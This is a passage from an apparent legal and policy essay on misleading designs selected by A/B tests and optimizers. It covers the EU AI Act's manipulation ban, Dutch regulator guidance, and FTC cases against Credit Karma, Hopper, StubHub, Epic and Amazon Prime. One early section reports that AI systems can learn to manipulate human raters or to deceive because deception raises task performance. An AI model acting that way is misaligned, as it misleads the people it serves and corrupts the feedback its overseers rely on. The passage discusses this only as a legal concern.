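Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with manipulation that nobody planned, but its wording is awkward. It prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

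The word "purposefully" causes the difficulty. On a literal reading, the distortion may be an unintended effect, but the technique itself must be purposeful. If only a person can have a purpose, a manipulative strategy that software discovered would fall outside the ban, whatever its effects.

The European Commission rejects that reading. Its guidelines define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, and state that the ban covers systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation. It might also learn during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly, because manipulating the raters can earn high ratings. The guidelines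 treat deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which the word "purposefully" does not apply. The Commission's description of this category includes systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance at the assigned task, which is essentially Willis's argument about optimizers.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines treat a chatbot's accidental false statements, or "hallucinations", in a similar way. The boundary is unclear, but a sensible test is whether training selected for the falsehood. A chatbot that invents a discount once has made an error, but if it keeps inventing discounts because they raise sales and its training rewards sales, the falsehood is no longer incidental, even though nobody asked for it.

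The Commission's reading fits the rest of the act, which defines an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives". It also gives more meaning to the words "or the effect". But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission itself says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines, and a defendant could reasonably argue that the legislature included "purposefully" to exclude behaviour that training produced by accident.

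Even on the broad reading, the ban would not cover most dark patterns. A plain A/B test whose results people read and act on is not an AI system, though a contextual bandit like Target's probably is. The larger obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. Financial loss counts, and the guidelines consider its severity, duration and scale and the vulnerability of the people affected, but they also require a material and significant effect on individuals. Losing $20 on a forgotten subscription would rarely qualify. Consumer law has no such threshold, as the European Commission acknowledges.

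The examples in the guidelines are therefore much more serious than a misleading sign-up page. In one, a company builds a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If serious injury is reasonably likely and the company has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the company wanted to improve users' health. Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. In practice this makes the standard resemble negligence, because a company can rely on not knowing what its system learned only if it made a reasonable effort to find out.

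The ban remains in force after the AI Act's first major revision, made in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, a guide to the changes, reports that the revision rolled back nothing already in force. The revision also added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December. They cover apps that create fake nude images and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

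### What the Dutch regulator expects of tests

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) tells businesses in its *Guidelines on the protection of the online consumer* (2024) that they are responsible for how their algorithms work and should test and monitor them. It also advises companies to measure whether customers would have made the same choices without the persuasion, as well as how much they buy. Managers should not judge designers and marketers on conversion rates alone, according to the guidelines.

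One instruction is that companies must not use A/B tests to find the way of presenting information that least affects sales, because the information is meant to help people decide. A warning about renewal charges, for instance, should put some people off. A company that tests ten wordings and keeps the one that gets no reaction may well have chosen a warning that nobody notices.

ACM also gives the example of a fashion shop that hires a firm to boost its sales. The firm's algorithm adds the message "Almost sold out!" to any product that shoppers view more than 200 times a day, for longer than 20 seconds, but buy fewer than five times. A/B tests show that the message raises sales. The message is misleading because it isn't based on stock levels, and the shop is responsible for it even though an outside firm wrote the rule. People chose the false message in this example, but the same reasoning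 would apply if software had picked it from a list, because the reasoning depends on whether the message is true.

Every variant that customers can reach must comply, including variants in a test. For the subscription page assembled from five elements, this requirement covers all nine misleading layouts, even if a bandit algorithm drops some of them within a day. A company with too many layouts to check by hand would have to restrict the elements or how they can be combined.

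The guidelines are ACM's interpretation of the law and don't bind a court, but ACM uses them as its standard for supervision. They also give a regulator an argument about knowledge, since a company that ignored published advice to test whether consumers understand can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

### Willis's problems of proof

Even if intent isn't required, Willis explains that an optimizer's lack of it still matters. Testimony and business records showing an intent to mislead are often powerful evidence that a practice does mislead, since a company that tried to fool its customers probably succeeded with some of them. When software finds the design, there may be no such record, because nobody intended to mislead.

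Her second problem is targeting. A judge can ask how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement, or an expert can show it to a random sample and count how many people are deceived. Neither method works well if the company showed that version of the advertisement only to a narrow group, at the times software predicted they would respond. An expert can't easily recruit people who match that group, and can't recreate a tired customer's late-night visit in a survey.

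The third problem is that a business may produce thousands of versions of a page. Willis argues that even a statistically representative sample would be too large for a court to analyse.

She proposes two changes that judges could make without new legislation. The first is to presume that when customers hold false beliefs about an important fact in a transaction, the business that benefits caused them, unless it shows that they came from somewhere else. The second goes further and treats profiting from customers' confusion as unfair whatever its source. Under either change, a regulator would ask a sample of customers what they thought they had bought instead of examining the company's thousands of pages.

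The weakness of both proposals is that some customers will misunderstand every offer. Some people misread even version A, and many participants in the main experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues chose wrongly on a neutral page. A business shouldn't be liable for every mistake, so a court would need a baseline, such as the error rate on the clearest page the company could reasonably have used. With such a baseline, the proposals look workable, at least for sales where customers can say afterwards what they believed.

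### Test logs as proof of knowledge

The problems Willis describes are also less severe where the company has kept its test results. An optimizer has to record which version each visitor saw and what the visitor did next. Those records come from the company's real customers, in settings that an outside expert can't recreate. They amount to the results of a randomized experiment, which Willis calls the gold standard of evidence, although the experiment measures clicks instead of beliefs.

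Logs also help a court deal with a large number of page versions. Amazon's algorithm soon settled on one layout, so a court interested in what most later customers saw could start with that layout. This approach would work for any optimizer that settles on a few versions, but not for Target, whose software never chooses a single page. A regulator could still ask which combinations scored unusually well with particular groups.

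A log's value as evidence of knowledge depends on what the company measured. Sign-up figures show that managers knew which page sold more. If the log also records refunds, complaints or cancellations after the first charge, it can show that they knew, or should have known, why that page sold more. The FTC made this kind of argument against the credit website Credit Karma, alleging that the company's own A/B tests revealed how customers responded to a misleading claim.

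This use of test results gives companies a reason to learn less. Suppose the subscription company is considering a short survey asking new customers what they think they have bought. Its file already shows 500 sign-ups against 400, and the survey would add that 150 customers were mistaken. The company would then have to either give up the sign-ups or keep the page with proof on record that it knew about the mistakes, so a cautious lawyer might advise against the survey. Dickinson raises a related concern that bans on dark patterns increase legal uncertainty and make companies less willing to experiment with new designs.

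Few companies would give up A/B testing, and gains like the one Ascend produced, to avoid a possible penalty. Companies are more likely to keep testing sign-ups and stop measuring customers' understanding. That would be worse for customers than less testing overall, because the optimizer would keep running without the information that could correct it.

No one knows how often this happens, but several rules already discourage it. Ignorance does not prevent an order to stop under Section 5 or the European directive. California's rule on deliberate ignorance and the words "fairly implied" in the American penalty provision make it risky to avoid the obvious question. Good records can also protect a company. A survey showing that customers understood the price would be a strong defence, as would the design documents that Hurwitz wants courts to consider.

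Deleting records is harder to deter. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but a routine policy of erasing test results after 90 days may be lawful if it starts early enough. *Comments to EDPB guidelines on dark patterns for social media* (2022), a response to draft guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, proposes a legal presumption that a platform used information for behavioural experiments. If such a presumption applied whenever a company could not produce its test history, deletion would no longer be the safer choice. A duty to keep the records would address the problem more directly, but neither Section 5 nor the 2005 directive contains one.

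## Cases in which a test picked the misleading version

Public documents describe tests at four companies that the FTC later accused of misleading customers: the credit website Credit Karma, the games company Epic Games, the ticket marketplace StubHub and the travel app Hopper. All four settled with the agency, so no court decided whether its allegations were true. The evidence about the tests ranges from a brief mention in Epic's case to percentages for every version in Hopper's.

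### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

Credit Karma helps people monitor their credit and recommends credit cards and other financial products from outside companies. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), from February 2018 to April 2021 the company told members they were "pre-approved" for products when no lender had approved them. The claim appeared in emails, in the app and on its website. One email congratulated the member on being pre-approved for an American Express card and had an "Apply now" button.

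The FTC alleged that, for many of these offers, lenders refused almost a third of applicants. Applying also triggered a "hard inquiry", a credit check that in many cases lowered the credit scores of people the lender then turned down. The emails included a warning that approval wasn't guaranteed, but in some it was a footnote more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link.

Credit Karma had run A/B tests comparing the pre-approval claim with wording about the member's chances, including a version that called the odds of approval "Excellent". "Pre-approved" won on click rate, the metric used in the tests. The public version of the complaint omits the size of the gain but quotes an internal document that attributed the extra clicks to the "certainty" the phrase gave people. If the FTC read that document correctly, the company knew why the phrase got more clicks.

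The complaint doesn't identify who first wrote the phrase. "Pre-approved" is familiar in credit marketing, and according to the footnote, members had met criteria American Express set for a pre-approved offer. Someone could have used the phrase out of habit, without planning to deceive. The test added a commercial reason to prefer it to less definite wording, and an explanation of its appeal.

The complaint doesn't give the dates of the tests. If they took place before February 2018, they may have led Credit Karma to adopt the phrase; later tests would have given it a reason to keep the phrase. In an article for businesses, the FTC accuses the company of "rejecting alternative ways to describe the offers", which is consistent with both possibilities.

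The alternative wasn't obviously honest either. "Excellent" is a generous description when lenders refuse almost a third of applicants, so the test may have compared a false statement with an exaggerated one. A click rate could not have revealed this, because a click counts the same whether the lender will accept or reject the applicant. In some emails, Credit Karma put the chance of approval at 90%, a figure the FTC alleged was also false.

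The best evidence that customers were confused came from the support desk. Training materials listed a common issue: complaints from people whose "pre-approved" applications had failed. One support agent agreed with an exasperated customer that the phrase ought to have its literal meaning. The agent added that if the company was offering only a good chance, "then we should call it that", proposing roughly the wording that had lost the test.

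The FTC alleged that the claims "pre-approved" and "90% odds" were false, misleading or unsupported. Its legal case did not depend on the tests. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted 5–0 to accept a settlement requiring Credit Karma to pay $3 million, stop making such claims and keep records of its future tests. In October 2024 the FTC announced it was sending customers more than $2.5 million in refunds.

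Credit Karma said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and did not use dark patterns, and it pointed out that the settlement did not contain the term, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Finalizes Consent Order Requiring Credit Karma to Pay $3M*. However, it has stopped using the pre-approval language, according to American Banker's *Credit Karma's $3 million fine for alleged false pre-approvals finalized*.

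### Epic Games and the refund path

The Epic case is much larger, but there is less evidence about testing. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons in *Fortnite* charged players who were only trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. Players who wanted a refund had to find the request option under the "Settings" tab, at the end of what the FTC called a "difficult and lengthy path".

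The allegation about testing concerns this second stage. According to Entrepreneur's summary, Epic tested and then added features that made it harder to undo a purchase or get a refund. "Tested" could mean an A/B test, but it could just as well mean a usability trial, in which staff watch a few people try to find a button. The summary includes no metric or result.

The agency also alleged that Epic obscured these features "purposefully", according to PC Gamer's *Epic slammed with half a billion dollars in FTC fines*. If so, people had decided to make refunds hard to find, and the tests helped them do it. That would make the design closer to a planned one than to one selected by tests, although it was clearly tested.

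Epic agreed to pay $245 million, and the FTC made the order final in March 2023. In December 2024 the FTC announced refunds of more than $72 million. The settlement also covered the confusing buttons and purchases by children without their parents' consent, so only some of the money, an unknown amount, relates to the refund path.

### StubHub's late fees

Economists have published detailed results of StubHub's test, but the reason for the company's decision is less certain.

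StubHub lets people resell tickets and adds its own fee, which in 2015 was about 15% of the ticket price. From January 2014 it included the fee in the first price a visitor saw. Between 19 and 31 August 2015 it showed half of its American visitors, chosen at random, a lower first price and added the fee at checkout. Several million people took part. StubHub shared the data with Blake, Moshary and colleagues, who analysed it in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020).

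Visitors who saw the fee late were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once during the experiment. Those who bought also spent 5.4% more on average and chose seats nearer the front. Together, the two effects would raise revenue per visitor by about 20% (1.141 × 1.054 ≈ 1.20), close to the measured 20.6%. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the gain to people choosing more expensive tickets.

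This experiment also recorded what visitors did before buying, which offers some evidence about why the late fee worked. Among visitors who reached the final page, 33.4% of those shown the full price from the start bought tickets, compared with 18.5% of those seeing the fee for the first time. Many in the second group were apparently surprised and left. Others went back to look at different tickets, sometimes repeatedly. Total sales still rose because so many more visitors reached the final page when the fee wasn't shown earlier.

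Some of the gain may have come from keeping visitors who would otherwise have left for a rival site whose first price looked lower. Showing the full price immediately could have lost StubHub these sales even if everyone understood its price perfectly. The experiment cannot completely separate this effect from confusion, though the number of people who left at checkout suggests that confusion accounted for a large part of the gain.

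Experience protected customers only partly. Showing fees late raised revenue by 15% among people with at least ten recorded earlier visits, compared with about 22% among new visitors. Over the next 12 months, people who had bought when fees were shown late were 3.3% less likely to stop using StubHub than those who had bought when fees were shown upfront. Blake and colleagues warn against reading much into that figure, because anyone who buys a ticket also learns whether StubHub is fast and reliable. Still, the result does not support Hurwitz's argument that customers punish an unfriendly design by leaving. Adding long-term retention to the metric would not have given a manager a reason to object to showing fees late.

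After the experiment, StubHub moved the whole site to late fees. The test may not fully explain that choice, because late fees had been StubHub's normal practice before 2014 and other ticket sellers used them too. In 2012, StubHub had run an earlier experiment on 99 Major League Soccer matches, showing full prices for 33 of them. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those 33 matches, although the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. StubHub adopted upfront fees despite this result and kept them for over a year and a half.

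The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against StubHub gives a different reason for the reversal. According to the agency, StubHub gave up full prices by August 2015 because competitors that displayed lower prices had an advantage. Blake and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* article about the change dated 31 August, the last day of the experiment, so the company may have decided before it had the final results. Both explanations could be true, since competition could have made managers want to return to late fees while the test showed how much they would gain. The design is probably test-selected, but proving it would take a message or meeting minutes showing that someone relied on the result.

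The legal cases came much later. In July 2024, Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, sued StubHub, alleging that it "intentionally hides the true price to boost profits". The company replied that its practices were lawful and consistent with industry norms, and that it supported federal and state solutions, according to Insurance Journal's *District of Columbia Sues StubHub Claiming It Inflates Ticket Prices With Deceptive* (2024).

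The FTC's case concerned only three days, 12 to 14 May 2025. On 12 May, a new federal rule took effect that requires sellers of live-event tickets to show the total price wherever they show any price. The FTC alleged that StubHub had planned to comply in stages and to leave National Football League tickets until last, because the league was about to publish its schedule and traffic would be exceptionally heavy. That week, for example, a ticket advertised at $236 carried another $59 in fees. An internal review the following month concluded that the "lowest lead-in price wins."

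StubHub agreed to pay $10 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026). The payment is for those three days, not for the choice the company made after its 2015 experiment.

### How Hopper's service fee became a tip

Hopper's case has the fullest evidence of the four, because the FTC describes the versions, the results and what the company did next. Hopper sells flights, hotel rooms and car rentals through its apps, which it advertised as having "no hidden fees". The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against Hopper shows one customer's screen from January 2022, with a total of $997.85 for a flight. The next screen invited the customer to swipe to book. Further down that screen, a $3 tip to Hopper and a $25 charge for "VIP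 Support", a faster customer service, were already switched on, and customers who swiped without scrolling down paid both without seeing them.

The tip began as a compulsory $5 service fee. The FTC alleged that Hopper tested four alternatives around the end of 2018. The fee was either visible or further down the screen, and either preselected or left for the customer to add. The table gives the share of customers who paid in each version.

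| Position of the fee | Preselected | Customer has to add it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible without scrolling | 25% | 15% |
| Hidden further down | 75% | 8% |

Hopper chose the hidden, preselected version and renamed the fee "Tip". The agency alleged that Hopper did so because of the test, which makes this the clearest example among the four cases of a company choosing a design based on a test.

That version succeeded because it combined hiding the fee with preselecting it. Compared with a visible fee that customers had to add themselves, preselecting the fee alone raised the payment rate by 10 percentage points, and hiding it alone lowered the rate by 7. If the two effects had added up, the combination would have had a payment rate of 18%. The actual rate was 75%, because customers couldn't switch off a charge they hadn't seen. Hopper's staff chose to test all four combinations, but the test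 could have found this one without their suspecting anything. Software that controlled the same two settings and aimed for revenue could have found it too, as long as it accounted for how pairs of parts work together, as Amazon's does.

An optional charge can also earn more than a compulsory one. The FTC alleged that the test showed the change would "double conversion rates". If that means completed bookings, 100 bookings with the compulsory fee, worth $500 in fees, would become 200 bookings, 150 of them with the tip, worth $750 in tips. Hopper would also have earned whatever it made on the additional trips.

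### The clearer screens that Hopper rejected

Hopper tested clearer versions several times after that. In 2021 it tried a screen on which the swipe button appeared only after the customer had scrolled far enough to see the two charges. Staff recorded "a big hit on Revenue" of more than $3 per transaction, and the company didn't adopt the screen. In 2023 it tried leaving the tip switched off. The share of customers who paid it fell by 98% for flights, 93% for car rentals and 80% for hotels, and Hopper didn't adopt that version either.

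The most detailed results concern VIP Support on flights in August 2023.

| How the app offered VIP Support | Share of customers who bought it |
|---|---|
| Hidden and preselected | 36.6% |
| Visible and preselected | 15.7% |
| On a pop-up screen, preselected | 4.7% |
| Visible, customer has to add it | 1.8% |
| Visible, with free basic support preselected | 1.17% |

The first two rows are the most informative, because the default is the same and only the visibility of the charge differs. Purchases fell by more than half once people could see what they were buying. The lower rows are harder to interpret, because some people who would accept a visible default don't bother to add the same product themselves, and their inaction doesn't prove that the default had deceived them. A Hopper manager noted that forcing customers to choose had also reduced flight conversion by 13%, on top of the $6.60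 in revenue per transaction lost by making VIP Support opt-in.

Hopper adopted the tip in 2018 because of a test, and later tests gave the company reasons to keep it. VIP Support seems to have started differently. An employee wrote in 2022 that Hopper had switched an optional fee on by default to survive the pandemic, which suggests that Hopper planned the change and that tests only helped to preserve it.

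Staff objected repeatedly. In July 2021 a principal software engineer told a colleague it was a struggle to see the fees as anything but deceptive design. A data scientist who heard the objection replied, "welcome to the club". In an internal discussion that December, one employee wrote that "we're tricking users", and another said more than 30 colleagues had been trying to fix the problem for over two years. A third thought it odd that anyone needed a quantitative metric to justify not charging people more than the last price they had seen.

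Hopper did have a metric, and the hidden charges scored better on it. The FTC alleged that the company, responding to one employee's concerns, acknowledged internally that VIP Support was "literally 100% of the gross profit that our air business derives". Customers were complaining throughout this period, and an internal presentation on app reviews from late 2022 reported that 29% of the negative reviews called Hopper a scam. Customers and staff had told Hopper's managers why the hidden version earned more, which a team that knows only which page won would not have learned.

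The company eventually made partial changes to the screens. In late 2023, after suspending the fees, it brought them back preselected but visible without scrolling. That year it also moved the tip to a separate screen that appeared after the customer had swiped to book. The screen offered $1, $5 and $9, and customers could refuse only by pressing an "X" in the corner. A project manager had recommended adding a "No thanks" option "in case the X isn't obvious", but the final version had none. The FTC describes no test behind this choice, so the available evidence suggests that the company, which had plenty of experience with testing, planned the design.

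### What the settlement cost Hopper

Hopper agreed in July 2026 to pay $35 million, according to the FTC. Inside Privacy reported in *FTC Settles with Hopper Over Hidden Fee Practices* (2026) that the money is for customers and that the settlement includes no civil penalty. The settlement also resolves allegations that Hopper exaggerated the benefits of VIP Support and a price-freezing product.

According to the complaint, Hopper took in about $85.6 million from the two fees from 2021 to 2023, including $67.6 million from VIP Support. The August 2023 test allows a rough estimate of how much of the VIP Support income came from people who wouldn't have paid if they had seen the charge. Making the preselected charge visible cut purchases by 57%, which would correspond to about $39 million of that income. Purchases fell by 95% when customers had to add VIP Support themselves, which would correspond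 to about $64 million.

Both figures apply one month's results for flights to three years of sales of every kind, and they ignore refunds, so they could be far from the true amounts. The estimated loss also depends heavily on the baseline, which is the difficulty that Willis's proposals face. A court that compared the hidden charge with a visible default would find a much smaller loss than one that compared it with no default. Even on the smaller estimate, the VIP Support income that depended on hiding the charge slightly exceeded the whole settlement.

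## Amazon Prime and the clearer designs that tests rejected

Amazon Prime is a much bigger business than Hopper, with members paying about $25 billion a year for fast delivery, video and other benefits. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) against Amazon and three of its executives alleges that staff tried for years to make the sign-up pages clearer, and that managers refused because clearer pages brought in fewer members. The complaint quotes many internal documents, but the case settled before a jury could weigh them, so the FTC's account remains an allegation. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), issued the week before the trial, covers some of the same evidence along with Amazon's replies.

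Many people joined Prime while buying something else. In 2018, a shopper heading to checkout might reach a full-page offer with an orange button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". The only way to refuse was a less prominent blue link labeled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The button started a free trial of Prime, which became a paid membership at $12.99 a month unless the shopper cancelled. The trial began even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase. The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom of the page, so a hurried shopper could easily think the button only selected a delivery speed.

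### Project Lucent, 2018

Two Amazon organizations dealt with this page. The Prime organization ran the membership programme, and Amazon judged it by the number of subscribers. The Shopping Design organization studied customers' complaints, and Amazon judged it partly by how many "frustrations" it eliminated. Shopping Design's researchers had been looking into mistaken sign-ups since 2016.

In 2018 the Prime organization ran a project called Lucent to make the page clearer. Its researchers found that shoppers couldn't tell from the button that they were joining Prime, that some missed the link to decline, and that the Prime branding, price and renewal terms were easy to overlook. The team then tested three changes on a small share of American customers.

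| Part of the page | Existing version | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Button to join | "Get FREE two-day shipping" | "Start your 30-day FREE trial" |
| Link to refuse | "Continue without fast, free shipping" | "No Thanks" |
| Price and automatic renewal | In the fine print | Also outside the fine print |

Sign-ups fell when Amazon tested clearer designs. The FTC's complaint gives a result for each change, but the figures are redacted in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon lost 2% of its sign-ups or 30%.

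Reduced confusion may not explain the whole fall in sign-ups, because the new button also dropped the words "two-day shipping", which may have attracted some people who understood the offer. But other evidence suggests that confusion mattered. According to the District Court, Neil Lindsay, the executive in charge of Prime, knew that changes to the button reduced the number of people who joined without consenting.

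Executives from Amazon's Prime and Shopping Design organizations met on 24 September 2018 to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was "willing to lose in order to prevent unintended Prime Signup". The Prime side opposed changes that would reduce subscriptions, and Shopping Design supported them. Each side defended the metric Amazon used to judge it. Shopping Design had no power over the checkout pages, and the Prime organization ended Lucent.

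Amazon varied the offer according to each customer's history, eligibility and shopping basket, so clearer and more confusing versions may well have been in use at the same time. Some pages from October 2018 had a button labeled "Start Your 30-Day Prime FREE Trial", which is even clearer than the wording Lucent tested.

### "While not hurting signups", 2019

Shopping Design took the dispute to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president. On 17 June 2019 he and Lindsay attended a meeting that began with everyone reading a memorandum. The memorandum said that "customers sign up without knowing they did" and warned that fixing the problem would reduce enrolment in the short term. Lindsay suggested making Prime as easy to decline as to join, an idea he called "scary".

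The FTC alleged that Grandinetti vetoed any change that would reduce enrolment. He told the Prime organization to improve the pages as much as it could "while not hurting signups".

Grandinetti's rule was very hard to meet. In the invented subscription example, the confusing page got 500 sign-ups, of which 350 were informed. A clearer page that produced only 20 mistaken sign-ups would need 480 informed ones to match it, or 37% more than the confusing page, and few changes of wording would persuade that many more people. Under the rule, staff could fix confusion only where it had little effect on sales, or where they could find enough new customers to replace the confused ones.

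His part in the decision is disputed. The FTC alleged that he had authority over both organizations, while Amazon produced evidence that Prime did not report to him directly until 2021. The court's ruling describes a meeting in March 2019 about the same problem, with the same sentence about customers signing up unknowingly. There may have been two meetings, or one of the dates may be wrong.

### Three months of clearer pages, 2020

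People in the Prime organization made the next attempt in a 2020 memorandum called "Prime Framework for Clarity". They acknowledged that Amazon had "accumulated a significant clarity debt" and asked whether leaders would accept "an initial membership hit to reset our clarity baseline". Jamil Ghani, the vice president responsible for Prime, approved a draft in June, and Lindsay agreed to support the plan in July.

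In September, Amazon made three changes to the full-page offer in the United States:

- A "No thanks" button replaced the link for refusing.
- The price appeared outside the terms and conditions.
- The button for joining now included the word "Prime" or "Free Trial".

Subscriptions fell, as staff had predicted. By November, according to the FTC, Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals. Lindsay and Ghani reviewed Prime's performance with other executives on 3 December, and the Prime organization withdrew the changes. The FTC alleged that the two men then made the withdrawal permanent.

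A group of designers and researchers objected within two weeks, urging Amazon not to "let financial impact impede efforts" to earn customers' trust. In January 2021, Ghani told Lindsay in an email that the September changes were close to the "minimum bar" of what they wanted to improve. But the changes also had "a significant negative impact".

Amazon launched the new pages without testing them against the old ones, so other events in the autumn of 2020 could have contributed to the drop. But the drop was consistent with the 2018 test, and Amazon's managers attributed it to the new pages.

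According to the FTC, Amazon kept the confusing page because of test results, and the executives who kept it had read why customers were confused. The origin of the old wording, "Get FREE two-day shipping", is less certain. It may originally have won a test, since Amazon regularly tested its checkout pages, but the public record doesn't establish that.

### Why clarity always looked like a loss

The 2020 memorandum called Amazon's approach "short sighted" because experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members and used the existing pages as the baseline. Any change that removed confusion therefore counted as a loss.

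In the invented example, suppose the company already uses the confusing page, which gets 500 sign-ups, and tests the clearer one, which gets 400. The report to managers will show a 20% fall. If the company counted only sign-ups by people who understood the offer, the same experiment would show a rise of about 9%, from 350 to 380.

The choice of baseline affects how managers see the difference in sign-ups between two pages, though not which page gets more. Amazon's targets assumed a membership that included people who had joined by mistake, so losing those people looked like losing customers. Another internal memo from 2020 said that clarity projects would "right size" the membership to "intentional and genuine members". This made each project "a bad guy to total Prime member balance", and such projects kept falling below the cut-off when the organization ranked its priorities.

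Resetting the baseline would have helped with the targets, but not with the problem of judging teams by sign-ups. If the company in the example accepted the 20% loss and adopted the clearer page, the next person to propose the confusing one could report a 25% increase in sign-ups. A team still judged by sign-ups would have a strong reason to switch back. The memorandum's more important suggestion was to consider the effect on members' trust and on the brand. But trust is slower and harder to measure than sign-ups, which a team can see on a dashboard the next morning.

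One employee complained to Ghani about the habits this produced. The employee wrote that "we congratulate when someone changes a headline color" without noticing that customers weren't even being told what they were signing up for.

A longer-term metric might not have changed the decision. Amazon knew that people who had joined unknowingly could go through "multiple billing cycles without using benefits". It had also studied how long customers had been members before they called to complain of an unintended sign-up, in categories from one monthly charge to twelve. If enough of Amazon's accidental members stayed past a break-even point like the 2.8 months in the invented example, the confusing page would also have brought in more revenue over a year.

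According to the FTC, when designers asked Lindsay about dark patterns, he replied that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme Prime was and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with this. Some accidental members probably did come to like Prime, but that doesn't help those who never noticed the charge, and a count of active memberships doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

### Changes under pressure from regulators

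By January 2021, Lindsay was less comfortable. He wrote to Ghani that he might "land in the same place", but he mentioned recent press coverage and the risk of regulatory action, and asked how Amazon's competitors handled sign-ups and cancellations. The memorandum that followed still advised against improving clarity abruptly because of the "shock to business performance".

The FTC formally demanded information about Prime on 16 March 2021. Lindsay and Ghani met Dave Clark, another senior executive, on 6 May. The FTC alleged that Amazon decided at or after this meeting to change both enrolment and cancellation because of pressure from the agency and European Union regulators.

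Amazon changed its American sign-up pages in 2022. It stopped using a page on which the preselected delivery option also enrolled the shopper in Prime. By the end of the year, the full-page offer on desktop stated in its main text that Prime "auto-renews for just $14.99/month". The FTC still considered the new pages misleading. On a phone, for instance, shoppers could see the price but had to scroll down or open a panel to learn about the automatic renewal.

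These changes don't fit the FTC's own summary. In paragraph 187 of the complaint, the agency alleged that Amazon experimented with clearer pages every year from 2018 to 2021, and that each time subscriptions fell and leaders ordered the changes undone. The complaint's detailed account fully matches that description only for 2020. In 2018 Amazon abandoned a small test. The account of 2019 includes a meeting and a veto but no experiment, and Amazon kept at least some of the changes it decided on in 2021.

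The detailed account is more believable than the summary and still damaging to Amazon. Amazon twice measured what it lost by using clearer pages, and both times it went back to the confusing version. It accepted lasting changes only once regulators were investigating. In September 2023 the FTC still described subscriber numbers as the measure of the Prime organization's performance, so the investigation seems to have changed the pages but not the metric.

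### Iliad, the cancellation process

The sign-up pages may have begun as careless advertising, but an internal document stated from the start that the process for leaving Prime was meant to improve Amazon's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". Amazon launched the process in 2016 and called it Iliad, the title of Homer's epic about the Trojan War.

Joining Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling on a desktop computer took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. A member had to find the Prime account page, open a menu and press "End Membership". That button only opened a page about the benefits the member would lose, followed by one offering other payment plans. The last page had five buttons, only one of which cancelled the membership immediately. Most of the other options along the way ended the process without cancelling.

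The FTC alleged that Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. This is a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, but it suggests that the process did what Amazon wanted.

The extra page can help a member, such as a student who discovers a cheaper plan and decides to stay. But in its measure, Amazon counted that student the same way as someone who gave up, or who left early believing the cancellation had gone through. Amazon's own designers and researchers reported that some members made that mistake. The court also cited evidence that many people who entered Iliad without cancelling used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days, which is hard to explain if they had been persuaded to stay.

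Amazon argued that Prime was easy to cancel. Its lawyer told the jury that cancelling through Iliad took about 40 seconds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* (2025). The company had also submitted research showing that consumers could find, understand and complete the process, and pointed out that members could cancel by telephone, online chat or email. The FTC replied that members very rarely used those alternatives. The 40-second figure presumably covers only people who finished, so it doesn't measure how many gave up.

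Iliad is best described as planned. Staff developed simpler versions, and the FTC alleged that executives rejected them because they would hurt the business, but the FTC describes no test in which a simpler version lost. One 2021 proposal, raised as a question in a memorandum, was to simplify cancellation for some members "while taking others through a longer path". This would have brought Iliad closer to the personalized interfaces that Susser warned about, but Lindsay and Ghani made no changes at that point.

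Regulators had more success. The "Cancel My Benefits" button on Iliad's first page only took members to the next page. Amazon relabelled it "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but did not make the change in the United States until October 2022. In the spring of 2023, shortly before the FTC sued, Amazon introduced a two-page cancellation process in the United States. Amazon's lawyer said it cut the average cancellation time to between 21 and 24 seconds.

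### How the documents came out

The FTC nearly missed much of this evidence. A year after its first demand, it had received fewer than 9,000 documents, taken from the files of eight employees Amazon had proposed. Then, in March 2022, the news site Business Insider published leaked material about Prime's sign-up and cancellation pages. The agency realized that much of this material was missing from what Amazon had handed over, and issued a broader demand.

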